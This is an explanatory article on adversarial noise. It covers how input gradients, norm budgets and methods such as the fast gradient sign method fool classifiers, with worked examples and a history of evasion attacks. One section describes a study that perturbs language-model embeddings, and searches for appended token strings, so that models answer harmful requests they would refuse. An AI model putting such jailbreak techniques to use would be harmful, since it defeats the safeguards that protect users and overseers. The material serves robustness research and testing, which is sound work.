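# Input gradients and adversarial noise: how a model's own gradient shows which small changes will fool it

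## Background: models, loss, gradients and adversarial noise

Adversarial noise is a pattern of small changes deliberately added to an input to make a trained model get it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, programs that label pictures. *Lecture 11* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), from the notes for an MIT course on deep learning, shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels "airliner" once it contains added noise too faint for a person to see. The usual way to find such noise is to differentiate the model's error with respect to the picture. Developers train the model with nearly the same calculation, but differentiate with respect to the model's internal settings.

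### Images, classifiers and loss

A computer stores a colour picture as an array of numbers with size height × width × 3. The 3 stands for the red, green and blue channels, and each entry is a whole number from 0 to 255. A picture 224 pixels on a side, a common input size for image classifiers, therefore holds 150,528 numbers. Greyscale pictures need only one channel, so each 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digit in MNIST, a dataset used in most of the early experiments, holds 784 numbers. Researchers often divide every value by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1, and one step on the original scale becomes 1/255, about 0.004. Both scales are common, so comparing noise sizes across papers requires checking which scale each paper uses.

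A classifier is a function from that array to a list of raw scores, called logits, with one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts the first class. The classifier's output for a given picture depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A modern network has millions or billions of them.

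The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is for a given input and its correct label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. The loss depends on the weights, the picture and the label, so changing any of them can raise or lower it.

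### Gradients and gradient descent

The derivative of a function of one variable at a point is its slope there, which measures how fast the output rises as the variable increases. A function of many variables has one slope for each variable, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. Suppose a loss depends on two weights, and the slopes at their current values are 2 and −0.5. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02, while raising the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.005.

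Gradient descent uses this list to reduce the loss. It moves each weight against its slope, by a small amount proportional to that slope. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight goes down by 0.02 and the second goes up by 0.005, which should reduce the loss by about 0.0425. This figure is approximate because the slopes change as the weights move, so training takes small steps and computes a new gradient after each one, usually on a new batch of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation makes this practical by computing all the slopes in one pass, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output backwards. Stepping with the gradient instead of against it increases the loss and is called gradient ascent.

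### Adversarial examples, noise masks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The noise mask is the array of changes, with the same shape as the input. It is added to the input and, despite its name, does not cover or select anything. For example, where the picture has a value of 120 and the mask has −3, the changed picture has 117. The result must still be a valid picture, so every value must stay between 0 and 255.

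The mask also has to be small. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner, and "airliner" would then be correct. The largest size allowed is called the budget, and most papers write it as the Greek letter epsilon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give one argument for a very strict budget. An 8-bit image already discards all detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. But they accept a budget as large as 0.25 on MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1), because each pixel there means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits. A sensible budget therefore depends on the data, and an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

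"Size" needs a definition too, and three are in common use. Each is a norm, a rule that turns an array into one non-negative number. Take a mask over three pixels with values 3, −4 and 0:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring signs. Here it is 4.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Here it is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Here it is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.

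The three can rank masks quite differently:

| Mask over three pixels | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| (4, −4, 4) | 4 | 6.9 | 12 |
| (12, 0, 0) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

All three masks fit within an L1 limit of 12, but an L-infinity limit of 4 excludes the last because it changes at least one value by more than 4, however small its other changes are. The gap between the norms widens with the number of pixels. A mask that changes each of 150,528 values by 1 has an L-infinity norm of 1, an L2 norm of about 388 and an L1 norm of 150,528. The choice of norm also affects what the noise looks like. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early contributors, attacks under L2 and L-infinity limits normally change all the pixels slightly, which gives a faint blur, while L1 limits lead to large changes in a few pixels,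 which look like grains of salt and pepper.

None of these norms measures what a person sees. Rotating a photo of a pig by a few degrees leaves it looking like a pig but changes many pixel values by a lot, so the rotation exceeds any tight norm limit. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts among the alternatives to a norm limit, and they advise choosing the set of permitted changes to suit the problem. Norms remain popular mostly because they are easy to compute and enforce.

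An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. In the older security literature, Biggio and Roli call these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks, and use "targeted" for attacks on a specific set of inputs or users. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs.

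An attacker can look for the smallest mask that makes the model answer wrongly, or for the mask that does the most damage within a fixed size limit, called the budget. Biggio and Roli think the field's main misconception about such attacks is that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. The smallest mask is a good measure of how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop where the model barely errs. For a security test, they prefer to fix the budget, record the model's accuracy under attack, and repeat with larger budgets to plot a curve. Of two models, the one that is more accurate on clean pictures may lose accuracy faster as the budget grows.

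### How researchers found the effect

People were fooling classifiers well before deep networks became popular. Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. A spammer could misspell the words that counted most towards spam and insert words typical of honest mail, starting with the words that had the largest weights to keep the message readable. The weights of such a filter are the gradient of its score with respect to the input, so these attacks already followed an input gradient, though a simple one that is the same for every message.

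Many researchers hoped that classifiers with more complicated, nonlinear formulas would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on just 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity was hard to invert. However, their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues saw that an attacker didn't need to invert the classifier, because the gradient of its score gives the direction in which the score changes fastest.

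*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, first published in 2013 and posted online in 2017) uses gradients to fool classifiers that give malicious files a positive score and legitimate files a negative one. "Evasion" is the security term for altering an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. The attack starts with a malicious file and changes it in repeated steps that lower its score. If a step goes beyond a maximum distance from the original, the attack moves the file back to the edge of the permitted region. The attack keeps lowering the score after the label flips, because a defender could catch a borderline case by adjusting the threshold slightly.

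Budgets also apply outside images. In the PDF experiment, each file became a list of keyword counts, and the budget was the number of keywords the attacker could add. The attacker could not remove keywords, since that tends to corrupt the file. With the detectors set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but Biggio and colleagues attributed this to a problem with the attack. The networks' scores were nearly flat in many places, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stalled at once. When they added a second term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack made progress again. A gradient attack can therefore fail because the gradient is useless, even if the model is not robust.

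In the same paper, an attack on MNIST made a linear classifier classify a 3 as a 7. The changes across the whole image could total at most 5,000 grey levels (an L1 limit), which is enough to turn about twenty pixels from black to white. The altered digit looked only slightly like a 7.

Szegedy and colleagues arrived at gradient-based perturbations in the same year, though not through work on security. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to visualise what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected the background or the shape of the object to change.

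Their method was a targeted smallest-mask attack. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they sought the mask r with the smallest L2 norm such that the model labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Because solving this exactly is hard, they instead minimised the sum of two terms, the size of the mask multiplied by a constant c and the loss the model would have if l were the correct label. The first term keeps the mask small, and the second pulls the image towards the wrong class. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that computes many gradients in succession, and searched over values of c to find a small mask that still made the model output l.

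"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original for every network and every image studied. In one figure, a row of unrelated pictures, each slightly altered, all receive the label "ostrich" from AlexNet, the network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 grey levels.

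Random noise fools these networks far less easily than adversarial noise does. For a small MNIST network with two hidden layers, adversarial masks with a typical change of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise with a typical change of 0.1 caused no errors on those images. In another demonstration, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. The networks tolerated a great deal of noise in most directions but failed in a few, which are easy to find with a gradient and which random sampling would almost never hit.

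L-BFGS was slow because each image needed its own long optimisation. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this with a single quick step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, by backpropagation, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Anyone who could train a network could now attack it with a few extra lines of code, and researchers could generate adversarial examples in bulk for testing and training.

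More than a decade later the problem is still open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Criminals seem to use gradients less than the research literature would suggest. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation. White-box gradient attacks are useful mainly for testing how well a model withstands an attacker who knows everything about it.

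Developers train a network by following gradients of its loss until it classifies nearly every ordinary picture correctly. An attacker can then use a gradient of the same loss to find a nearly invisible change that makes the network misclassify almost any of those pictures. It is still puzzling why gradients are useful both for training a model and for fooling it, and why such a small change is enough. Most people who might attack a commercial model cannot see its weights, so they cannot compute its gradient. Whether that protects the model depends on how well they can estimate the gradient from the model's answers or approximate it using a model of their own.

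## Computing the gradient for the input instead of the weights

Training holds the input x and the correct label y fixed and moves the weights w to lower the loss. An untargeted attack holds w and y fixed and moves x to raise it. Pardo (2020), in *Adversarial Examples*, a set of lecture slides, writes the two procedures as almost identical pseudocode. With η for the step size, they are:

- Training: new w = w − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to w)
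- Attacking: new x = x + η × (gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The only differences from training are that the input changes instead of the weights and the sign of the update is reversed. In a targeted attack, the sign is the same as in training, because the attacker replaces y with the label they want and lowers the loss for it. Pardo also describes the difference geometrically, saying that training moves the boundary between the classes, while an attack moves a data point across it.

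### Backpropagation down to the pixels

Take a network with one hidden layer. It multiplies the picture x by a weight matrix W₁ and adds biases, which gives a vector a. It replaces the negative entries of a with zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂ to get the logits. Backpropagation goes through these operations in reverse:

1. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the correct one, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the first class is right, the derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09.
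2. Multiplying these by the transpose of W₂ gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each hidden value.
3. Where an entry of a was negative, the derivative becomes zero, because the ReLU output there does not react to small changes. The resulting vector δ is the error signal at the first layer.
4. Multiplying δ by the picture gives the weight gradient, δxᵀ. Multiplying the transpose of W₁ by δ gives the input gradient, W₁ᵀδ.

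A deeper network repeats steps 2 and 3 for each extra layer. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, write step 4 as a pair of equations. They note that most networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, start by multiplying the input by a weight matrix, so the equations apply widely.

The two products differ because each entry of a is a sum of weights times pixels, and the derivative of a weight times a pixel with respect to either one is the other. If a pixel is black, with value 0, the weights that multiply it get zero gradient from that picture. The pixel's own entry in the input gradient can still be large, because that entry depends on the weights.

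Each pixel feeds every hidden value, so its entry in W₁ᵀδ adds up its effects on the loss through all of them. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit and 128 hidden values, the first layer's weight gradient has 100,352 entries, while the input gradient has 784, one per pixel.

One backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value because the loss is a single number. Backpropagation carries only one derivative for each value in a layer, and the last multiplication turns these into derivatives for all the pixel values at once. Another way to estimate the gradient is to change one pixel value at a time, rerun the network and measure how the loss changes. For a colour picture 224 pixels on a side, this would take 150,528 extra runs, a number that black-box attackers have to find ways to reduce.

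Training software normally skips W₁ᵀδ because training never changes the pictures. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, pointed out that standard backpropagation does not use this gradient, although one more step back from the first hidden layer would produce it. PyTorch, a popular deep learning library, computes this gradient only if the user requests it. To request it, Inkawhich (2018), in the PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation*, sets the picture's `requires_grad` attribute to true before running the network.

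The extra product adds little computation if a backward pass is happening anyway. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) took both gradients from every backward pass while training a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the fact that the picture enters the network only at the first layer. They held the error signal from the later layers fixed for a few steps and recomputed only the first layer as the picture changed. The stored signal becomes less accurate as the picture changes, so a full pass then refreshes it. Their method trained robust networks in about a fifth to a quarter of the time such training usually takes.

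### A four-pixel model worked in full

Logistic regression is a classifier with two classes and no hidden layer, so the gradients for the weights and the input each fit on one line. It computes a score s = w·x + b and turns it into the probability of label 1, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In this example, the weights are w = (2, −1, 3, −2), the bias is b = −0.6, and the picture is x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), whose correct label is 1.

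The score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.5. The probability of label 1 is 0.622, so the model is right but not very confident, and the loss is −ln 0.622 = 0.474. The error term is the probability minus the label, 0.622 − 1 = −0.378. Both gradients are multiples of it:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value x | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weight w | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
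| Weight gradient (error × x) | −0.189 | −0.151 | −0.113 | −0.076 |
| Input gradient (error × w) | −0.755 | 0.378 | −1.133 | 0.755 |

Every entry of the weight gradient is negative, so a training step raises all four weights. The input gradient has mixed signs, so an attacker raises the loss by darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixels 2 and 4. Changing pixel 3 has the largest effect. Each entry is easy to check by hand. For example, raising pixel 3 by 0.01 should change the loss by about −0.0113, and recomputing the loss gives −0.0112.

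With η = 0.1 for both steps, one training step, which also moves the bias, lowers the loss from 0.474 to 0.453. One attack step instead changes the picture to about (0.424, 0.438, 0.187, 0.276) and raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.787. The probability of label 1 falls to 0.455, so the model gives the wrong label. The attack step had no budget, and keeping the mask within one requires another rule.

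The attack step did more because the input gradient is longer, with a Euclidean length of 1.60 compared with 0.28 for the gradient of the four weights. The ratio, about 5.8, is the length of w divided by the length of x. Ma and Ying prove an inequality of the same form for deeper networks: the output's gradient with respect to the input is at most as long as its gradient with respect to the first layer's weights, multiplied by the size of those weights and divided by the length of the input. They also trained networks on two image datasets with various step sizes and batch sizes, and those with a small weight gradient tended to have a small input gradient too.

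### Choosing what to differentiate

An attacker can differentiate the score instead of the loss. In the four-pixel model, the gradient of the score is w, and the gradient of the loss is −0.378w. So with two classes, the choice affects the gradient's length and sign but not the line along which an attacker should change the input.

With three or more classes, it also affects the direction. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes every wrong logit up relative to the correct one, in proportion to the wrong class's probability. In the three-class example above, the second class gets a weight of 0.24 and the third 0.09. An attacker can instead target only the most likely wrong class by differentiating the margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Lowering the correct logit alone is riskier, because the wrong logits may fall with it.

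The margin is closer to what an untargeted attacker wants, since the label changes exactly when the margin becomes positive. A high loss doesn't guarantee that the label changes. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the loss is 0.92 and the model is right. With 0.48, 0.51 and 0.01, the loss is only 0.73, but the model is wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example with a budget of 0.8. The mask that maximises the cross-entropy loss, (0, 0.8), leaves the label correct, while a mask of the same length that maximises the margin changes it. Optimising the loss better would not have helped, since the attack had already found the maximum.

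*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared seven quantities to optimise in targeted attacks on MNIST. The logit margin was the most effective. With randomly chosen target labels, it succeeded on every image with an average L2 distortion of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but with an average distortion of 4.35. Using the margin between probabilities instead of logits reduced the success rate to 44%. The softmax is nearly flat when the model is confident, so an attack that starts from a confident prediction has a very small gradient to follow.

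That flatness can also make the computed gradient exactly zero. Suppose we multiply the weights and bias of the four-pixel model by 40. The score goes from 0.5 to 20, but no picture's score changes sign, so the model is as easy to fool as before. The probability is now about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The error term then becomes 0, and so does the input gradient. The gradient of the score is 40 times w, so it still shows which small changes will fool the model.

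*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) calculates where this rounding starts in standard software. It starts when the correct logit exceeds the log of the other logits' summed exponentials by about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit, or only 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format. Past that point, the software returns zero for the loss's derivative with respect to the correct logit but keeps accurate, tiny values for the wrong ones. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, for example, the reported loss is zero. Barron and colleagues study the effect on training, but it also affects attacks. An input gradient built from these values still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the correct one, so it can point in the wrong direction as well as being very small. They fix this by computing the missing derivative as minus the sum of the others.

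When the gradient is close to zero, the attack stalls even though the model is no more robust. This happened when Biggio and colleagues attacked neural-network PDF detectors. Carlini and Wagner found the same problem with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a constant and then removes the division. With a constant of 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The loss gradients mostly rounded to zero and earlier attacks failed, but attacks using the logit margin succeeded on every image.

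Gradients can also be zero in models that nobody has tried to defend. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), ordinary classifiers trained to tell marked from unmarked ballot images had zero gradients under cross-entropy. One known remedy divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that multiplying all the logits by 40 makes no difference. But a two-class model has no third logit. Using the margin without the division was enough to make the attack work.

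Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when differentiating. They then multiply the result by a factor chosen to minimise rounding error. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy or either kind of margin.

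Cross-entropy sometimes gives a slightly stronger attack than the margin, though. Shafahi and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 100 steps per image. The network's accuracy was 45.29% when the attack used the gradient of cross-entropy and 46.52% when it used the gradient of the margin, so a careful test should try both.

### Dropout and preprocessing

Leaving dropout on and leaving batch normalisation in training mode are two common coding mistakes that produce a gradient for the wrong function. Dropout sets randomly chosen hidden values to zero during training, which discourages the network from relying on a few of them. If it stays on during an attack, each backward pass gives the gradient of a different thinned-out network instead of the network that people will use. Inkawhich turns dropout off by switching the model to evaluation mode. This also changes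 batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using averages over the batch. In training mode, the gradient for one picture would depend on the other pictures in its batch.

The other mistake concerns preprocessing. Inkawhich's digit classifier takes normalised pictures, made by subtracting 0.1307 from each pixel and dividing the result by 0.3081. The tutorial computes the gradient for the normalised picture, converts the picture back to the 0-to-1 scale, adds the mask, clips the result to the valid range and normalises it again. This works because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, and dividing by a positive number does not change them. An attack that uses the sizes of the entries has to multiply them by 1/0.3081, or about 3.2.

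Adding the mask on the wrong scale is worse. A change of 0.1 to the normalised picture changes the real one by only 0.031, so the attack uses less than a third of its budget and the model looks more robust than it is. It is safest to put all the preprocessing inside the function that the software differentiates, so that it computes the gradient for the original pixels. Resizing and normalising work there without trouble, but rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the tester has to replace it with an approximation.

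### Where the symmetry ends

Training and attacking use the same derivatives for different purposes. Training has to find one set of weights that works for many pictures, so it averages the weight gradient over a batch, and much of each picture's gradient is cancelled by the others. An attack computes a separate gradient for each picture and follows it without this cancellation. The algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues does both in the same loop. After each backward pass, it updates the weights using the batch average and each picture using its own gradient.

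*The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) proves that a small change to the input is equivalent to some small change to the weights of a layer. In the four-pixel model, lowering pixel 3 by 0.03 reduces the score by 0.09, and so does lowering its weight by 0.3. However, the equivalence holds for only one picture at a time. Unlike the altered pixel, the new weight also changes the score of every other picture in which pixel 3 is not black, which may make the model worse overall.

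Training also has to produce weights that generalise to pictures the model has never seen, while an attacker only needs a mask that works on the picture being attacked. But the attacker must produce a valid picture and keep the change within a set budget, and ordinary training has no such limit on how far it can move the weights. Zhang and colleagues write adversarial training as a game in which the weights minimise the average loss over all the data, while each picture has its own mask that maximises its loss within the budget.

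### Predicting the gradient without a backward pass

Even a one-step attack needs a backward pass, which is slow for a large model. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) found a way to skip that pass. They attacked language models, which turn each piece of text (a token) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack adds a small mask to the embeddings so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

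Ciosek and colleagues first run ordinary forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts. At each token, they record the hidden state (the list of values at an intermediate layer) and the true input gradient, scaled to length 1. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the hidden state. To attack a new prompt, they run the model forward only as far as that layer, apply the formula and shift each input value according to the sign of its predicted gradient. They prove that a linear formula gives the best possible prediction from the hidden state in idealised, infinitely wide networks, but the proof does not cover real models.

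On Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, the attack processed 60.5 prompts per second instead of 5.1. It succeeded on 6.8% of them instead of 12.6%, but successful attacks per second still rose from 0.65 to 4.11, an increase of 532%. These rates count only the time spent making the mask. The loss in accuracy varied a lot between models and between two standard collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench:

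| One-step attack success | HarmBench, exact gradient | HarmBench, predicted | JailbreakBench, exact gradient | JailbreakBench, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 0.0% |

The JailbreakBench figures are rough because they come from only 50 prompts per model, but two of the three attacks stopped working altogether. Repeating the step does not make up for poorly predicted gradients. On HarmBench with Qwen2.5-3B, ten steps with exact gradients raised the success rate to 72.1%, while ten steps with predicted gradients reached only 18.7%. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors build up from step to step.

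Predicted gradients worked better when the attack could check them. In a separate experiment, the attack searched for a string of real tokens to append to the request. It used the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then computed the true loss for candidates from that list. On HarmBench, this succeeded on 50.9% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones, and the predicted gradients produced successful attacks about twice as fast.

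The method still needs white-box access, both to read hidden states and to compute the true gradients for fitting. The formula applies to one model, layer and objective, and may need refitting for a new kind of prompt. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, so the faster attack would save time overall only after roughly 1,300 to 2,100 prompts. This could be worthwhile for someone generating adversarial examples in bulk, but a robustness test needs the strongest attack available, which so far uses exact gradients.

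## Turning the gradient into a noise mask of limited size

The attack step in the four-pixel example moved each pixel by 0.1 times its entry in the input gradient, with no limit on the total change. When the mask's size is limited, the attacker wants the largest possible rise in loss within that limit. The best mask depends on which norm measures its size.

### Signs, magnitudes and the budget

The input gradient has the same shape as a noise mask. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing or decreasing that pixel raises the loss: increasing it if the entry is positive, decreasing it if negative. The magnitude is the rise in loss per unit of change. In the four-pixel model the gradient is (−0.755, 0.378, −1.133, 0.755), so a small decrease in pixel 3 raises the loss about three times as much as an equal increase in pixel 2.

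Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can ignore the gradient's magnitudes. A limit of 0.1 lets each pixel move by up to 0.1 whatever the others do, so even pixel 2, which matters least, should move by the full 0.1. Under an L1 limit, all the pixels share one total, so any change to pixel 2 leaves less for pixel 3, where the same change would have three times the effect. An L2 limit falls between the two. Because it adds up squares, changing one pixel by 0.2 uses as much of the limit as changing four pixels by 0.1 each. The attacker should therefore spread the change across the pixels, but give more of it to those that matter more.

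The gradient's overall length is a poor guide to how large the mask should be. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that the gradient at an unaltered picture is typically too small for an attack to make efficient progress by adding it directly. Attacks therefore keep the gradient's pattern and use the budget to set the mask's size. This rescaling works when the gradient is tiny but accurate, but not when it has rounded to exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the mask is blank.

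### The best first-order mask for each norm

Write g for the input gradient and δ for the mask. For a small mask, the Taylor expansion of the loss gives

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum, over all the pixels, of the gradient entry times the mask entry. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope and ignores its curvature. The best first-order mask is the δ that makes g·δ as large as possible within the budget ε.

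- Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel contributes gᵢδᵢ to the sum, and δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε. The contribution is largest when δᵢ is ε with the sign of gᵢ, which gives ε|gᵢ|. The best mask is ε × sign(g), and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.
- Under an L2 limit, g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points the same way as g and uses the whole budget. The best mask is ε × g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.
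- Under an L1 limit, each unit of change earns at most the largest absolute entry of g. The best mask spends everything on that one pixel, and the loss rises by ε times that entry.

In each case, the predicted rise in the loss is ε times a norm of the gradient, called the dual of the norm that limits the mask. The L1 and L-infinity norms are duals of each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) state the general result in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, an attack of size ε under the Lp norm raises the loss by ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

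To judge a model's robustness to L-infinity noise from its gradient, a tester should estimate the damage by adding up the absolute values of all the gradient's entries. The largest entry could be tiny while the sum is large, especially for a picture with many pixels.

Only the L2 mask points along the gradient. For an image with two pixels, an L-infinity limit allows masks within a square, an L2 limit allows masks within a disc, and an L1 limit allows masks within a diamond. The best L-infinity mask is at a corner of the square and the best L1 mask is at a tip of the diamond, and either can point well away from the gradient's direction.

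### The four-pixel model with a budget

The picture is (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the score is 0.5 and the probability of the correct label is 0.622. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the sign mask is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Changing each pixel lowers the score by 0.1 times the size of its weight, for a total of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. The score drops to −0.3 and the probability to 0.426, so the label flips.

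The sign mask has an L2 length of 0.2 and an L1 size of 0.4. Using these values as the L2 and L1 budgets makes the comparison fair, because the sign mask fits within both.

| Budget | Best mask | Fall in score | New probability | Predicted rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.800 | 0.426 | 0.302 | 0.380 |
| L2, 0.2 | (−0.094, 0.047, −0.141, 0.094) | 0.849 | 0.414 | 0.320 | 0.408 |
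| L1, 0.4 | (−0.1, 0, −0.3, 0) | 1.100 | 0.354 | 0.415 | 0.563 |

The L2 mask does a little more damage than the sign mask because it moves some of the change from pixel 2 to pixel 3. The L1 mask concentrates the change further. It uses two pixels instead of one because pixel 3 starts at 0.3 and cannot go below 0, so the last 0.1 of the change has to go to another pixel. Pixel 4 would have worked as well as pixel 1, since their weights are the same size.

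All the predictions are too low because the first-order estimate leaves out the curvature of the loss. The score is exactly linear in the pixels, but the loss curves upwards as the score falls. The estimate still picks the best mask here, because in this model the lowest score always gives the highest loss. In a deep network the score is also nonlinear in the pixels, so the mask the estimate picks may not be the best one.

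Suppose the attacker instead chooses each pixel's sign by tossing a coin. The mask still has an L-infinity size of 0.1, but the average change in score is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.424. Only two of the 16 possible sign patterns lower the score by more than 0.5 and flip the label: the sign mask and the pattern that differs from it only at pixel 2. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected product of any fixed direction with zero-mean noise is zero, so random noise often has essentially no effect and can even lower the loss. A random mask has a 1 in 8 chance of flipping the label in this four-pixel example, but almost no chance in a real picture.

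The usual budgets for the three norms are much less evenly matched than those in the table. For CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 values between 0 and 1, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 as the standard choices, and uses 12 for L1. A full sign mask at 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74 and an L1 size of about 96, far above both of the other limits. This makes it hard to compare a model's accuracy under one budget with its accuracy under another. Maini and colleagues built an attack that covers all three norms. At each step, it computes the best move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

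### Clipping to valid pixel values

Adding a mask can push a pixel out of range. A pixel at 0.95 with a mask entry of 0.1 would reach 1.05, which is brighter than white, so the attack clips it to 1. On MNIST, where most of each picture is pure black, clipping cancels every mask entry that would darken the background.

With an L-infinity budget, the attacker can build the sign mask first and clip it afterwards without making the attack weaker than it has to be. Each pixel has its own permitted interval, and although clipping shortens it at one end, the best choice is still the end that the gradient's sign points to. Pixels share an L2 or L1 budget, so if clipping reduces the change to one pixel, the unused budget should go to others.

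Under an L1 limit, an attacker who ignores the valid range would choose a mask of −0.4 on pixel 3 alone for the four-pixel model. Clipping reduces it to −0.3, which leaves a quarter of the budget unused, and the score falls by 0.9 instead of the 1.1 possible within the valid range.

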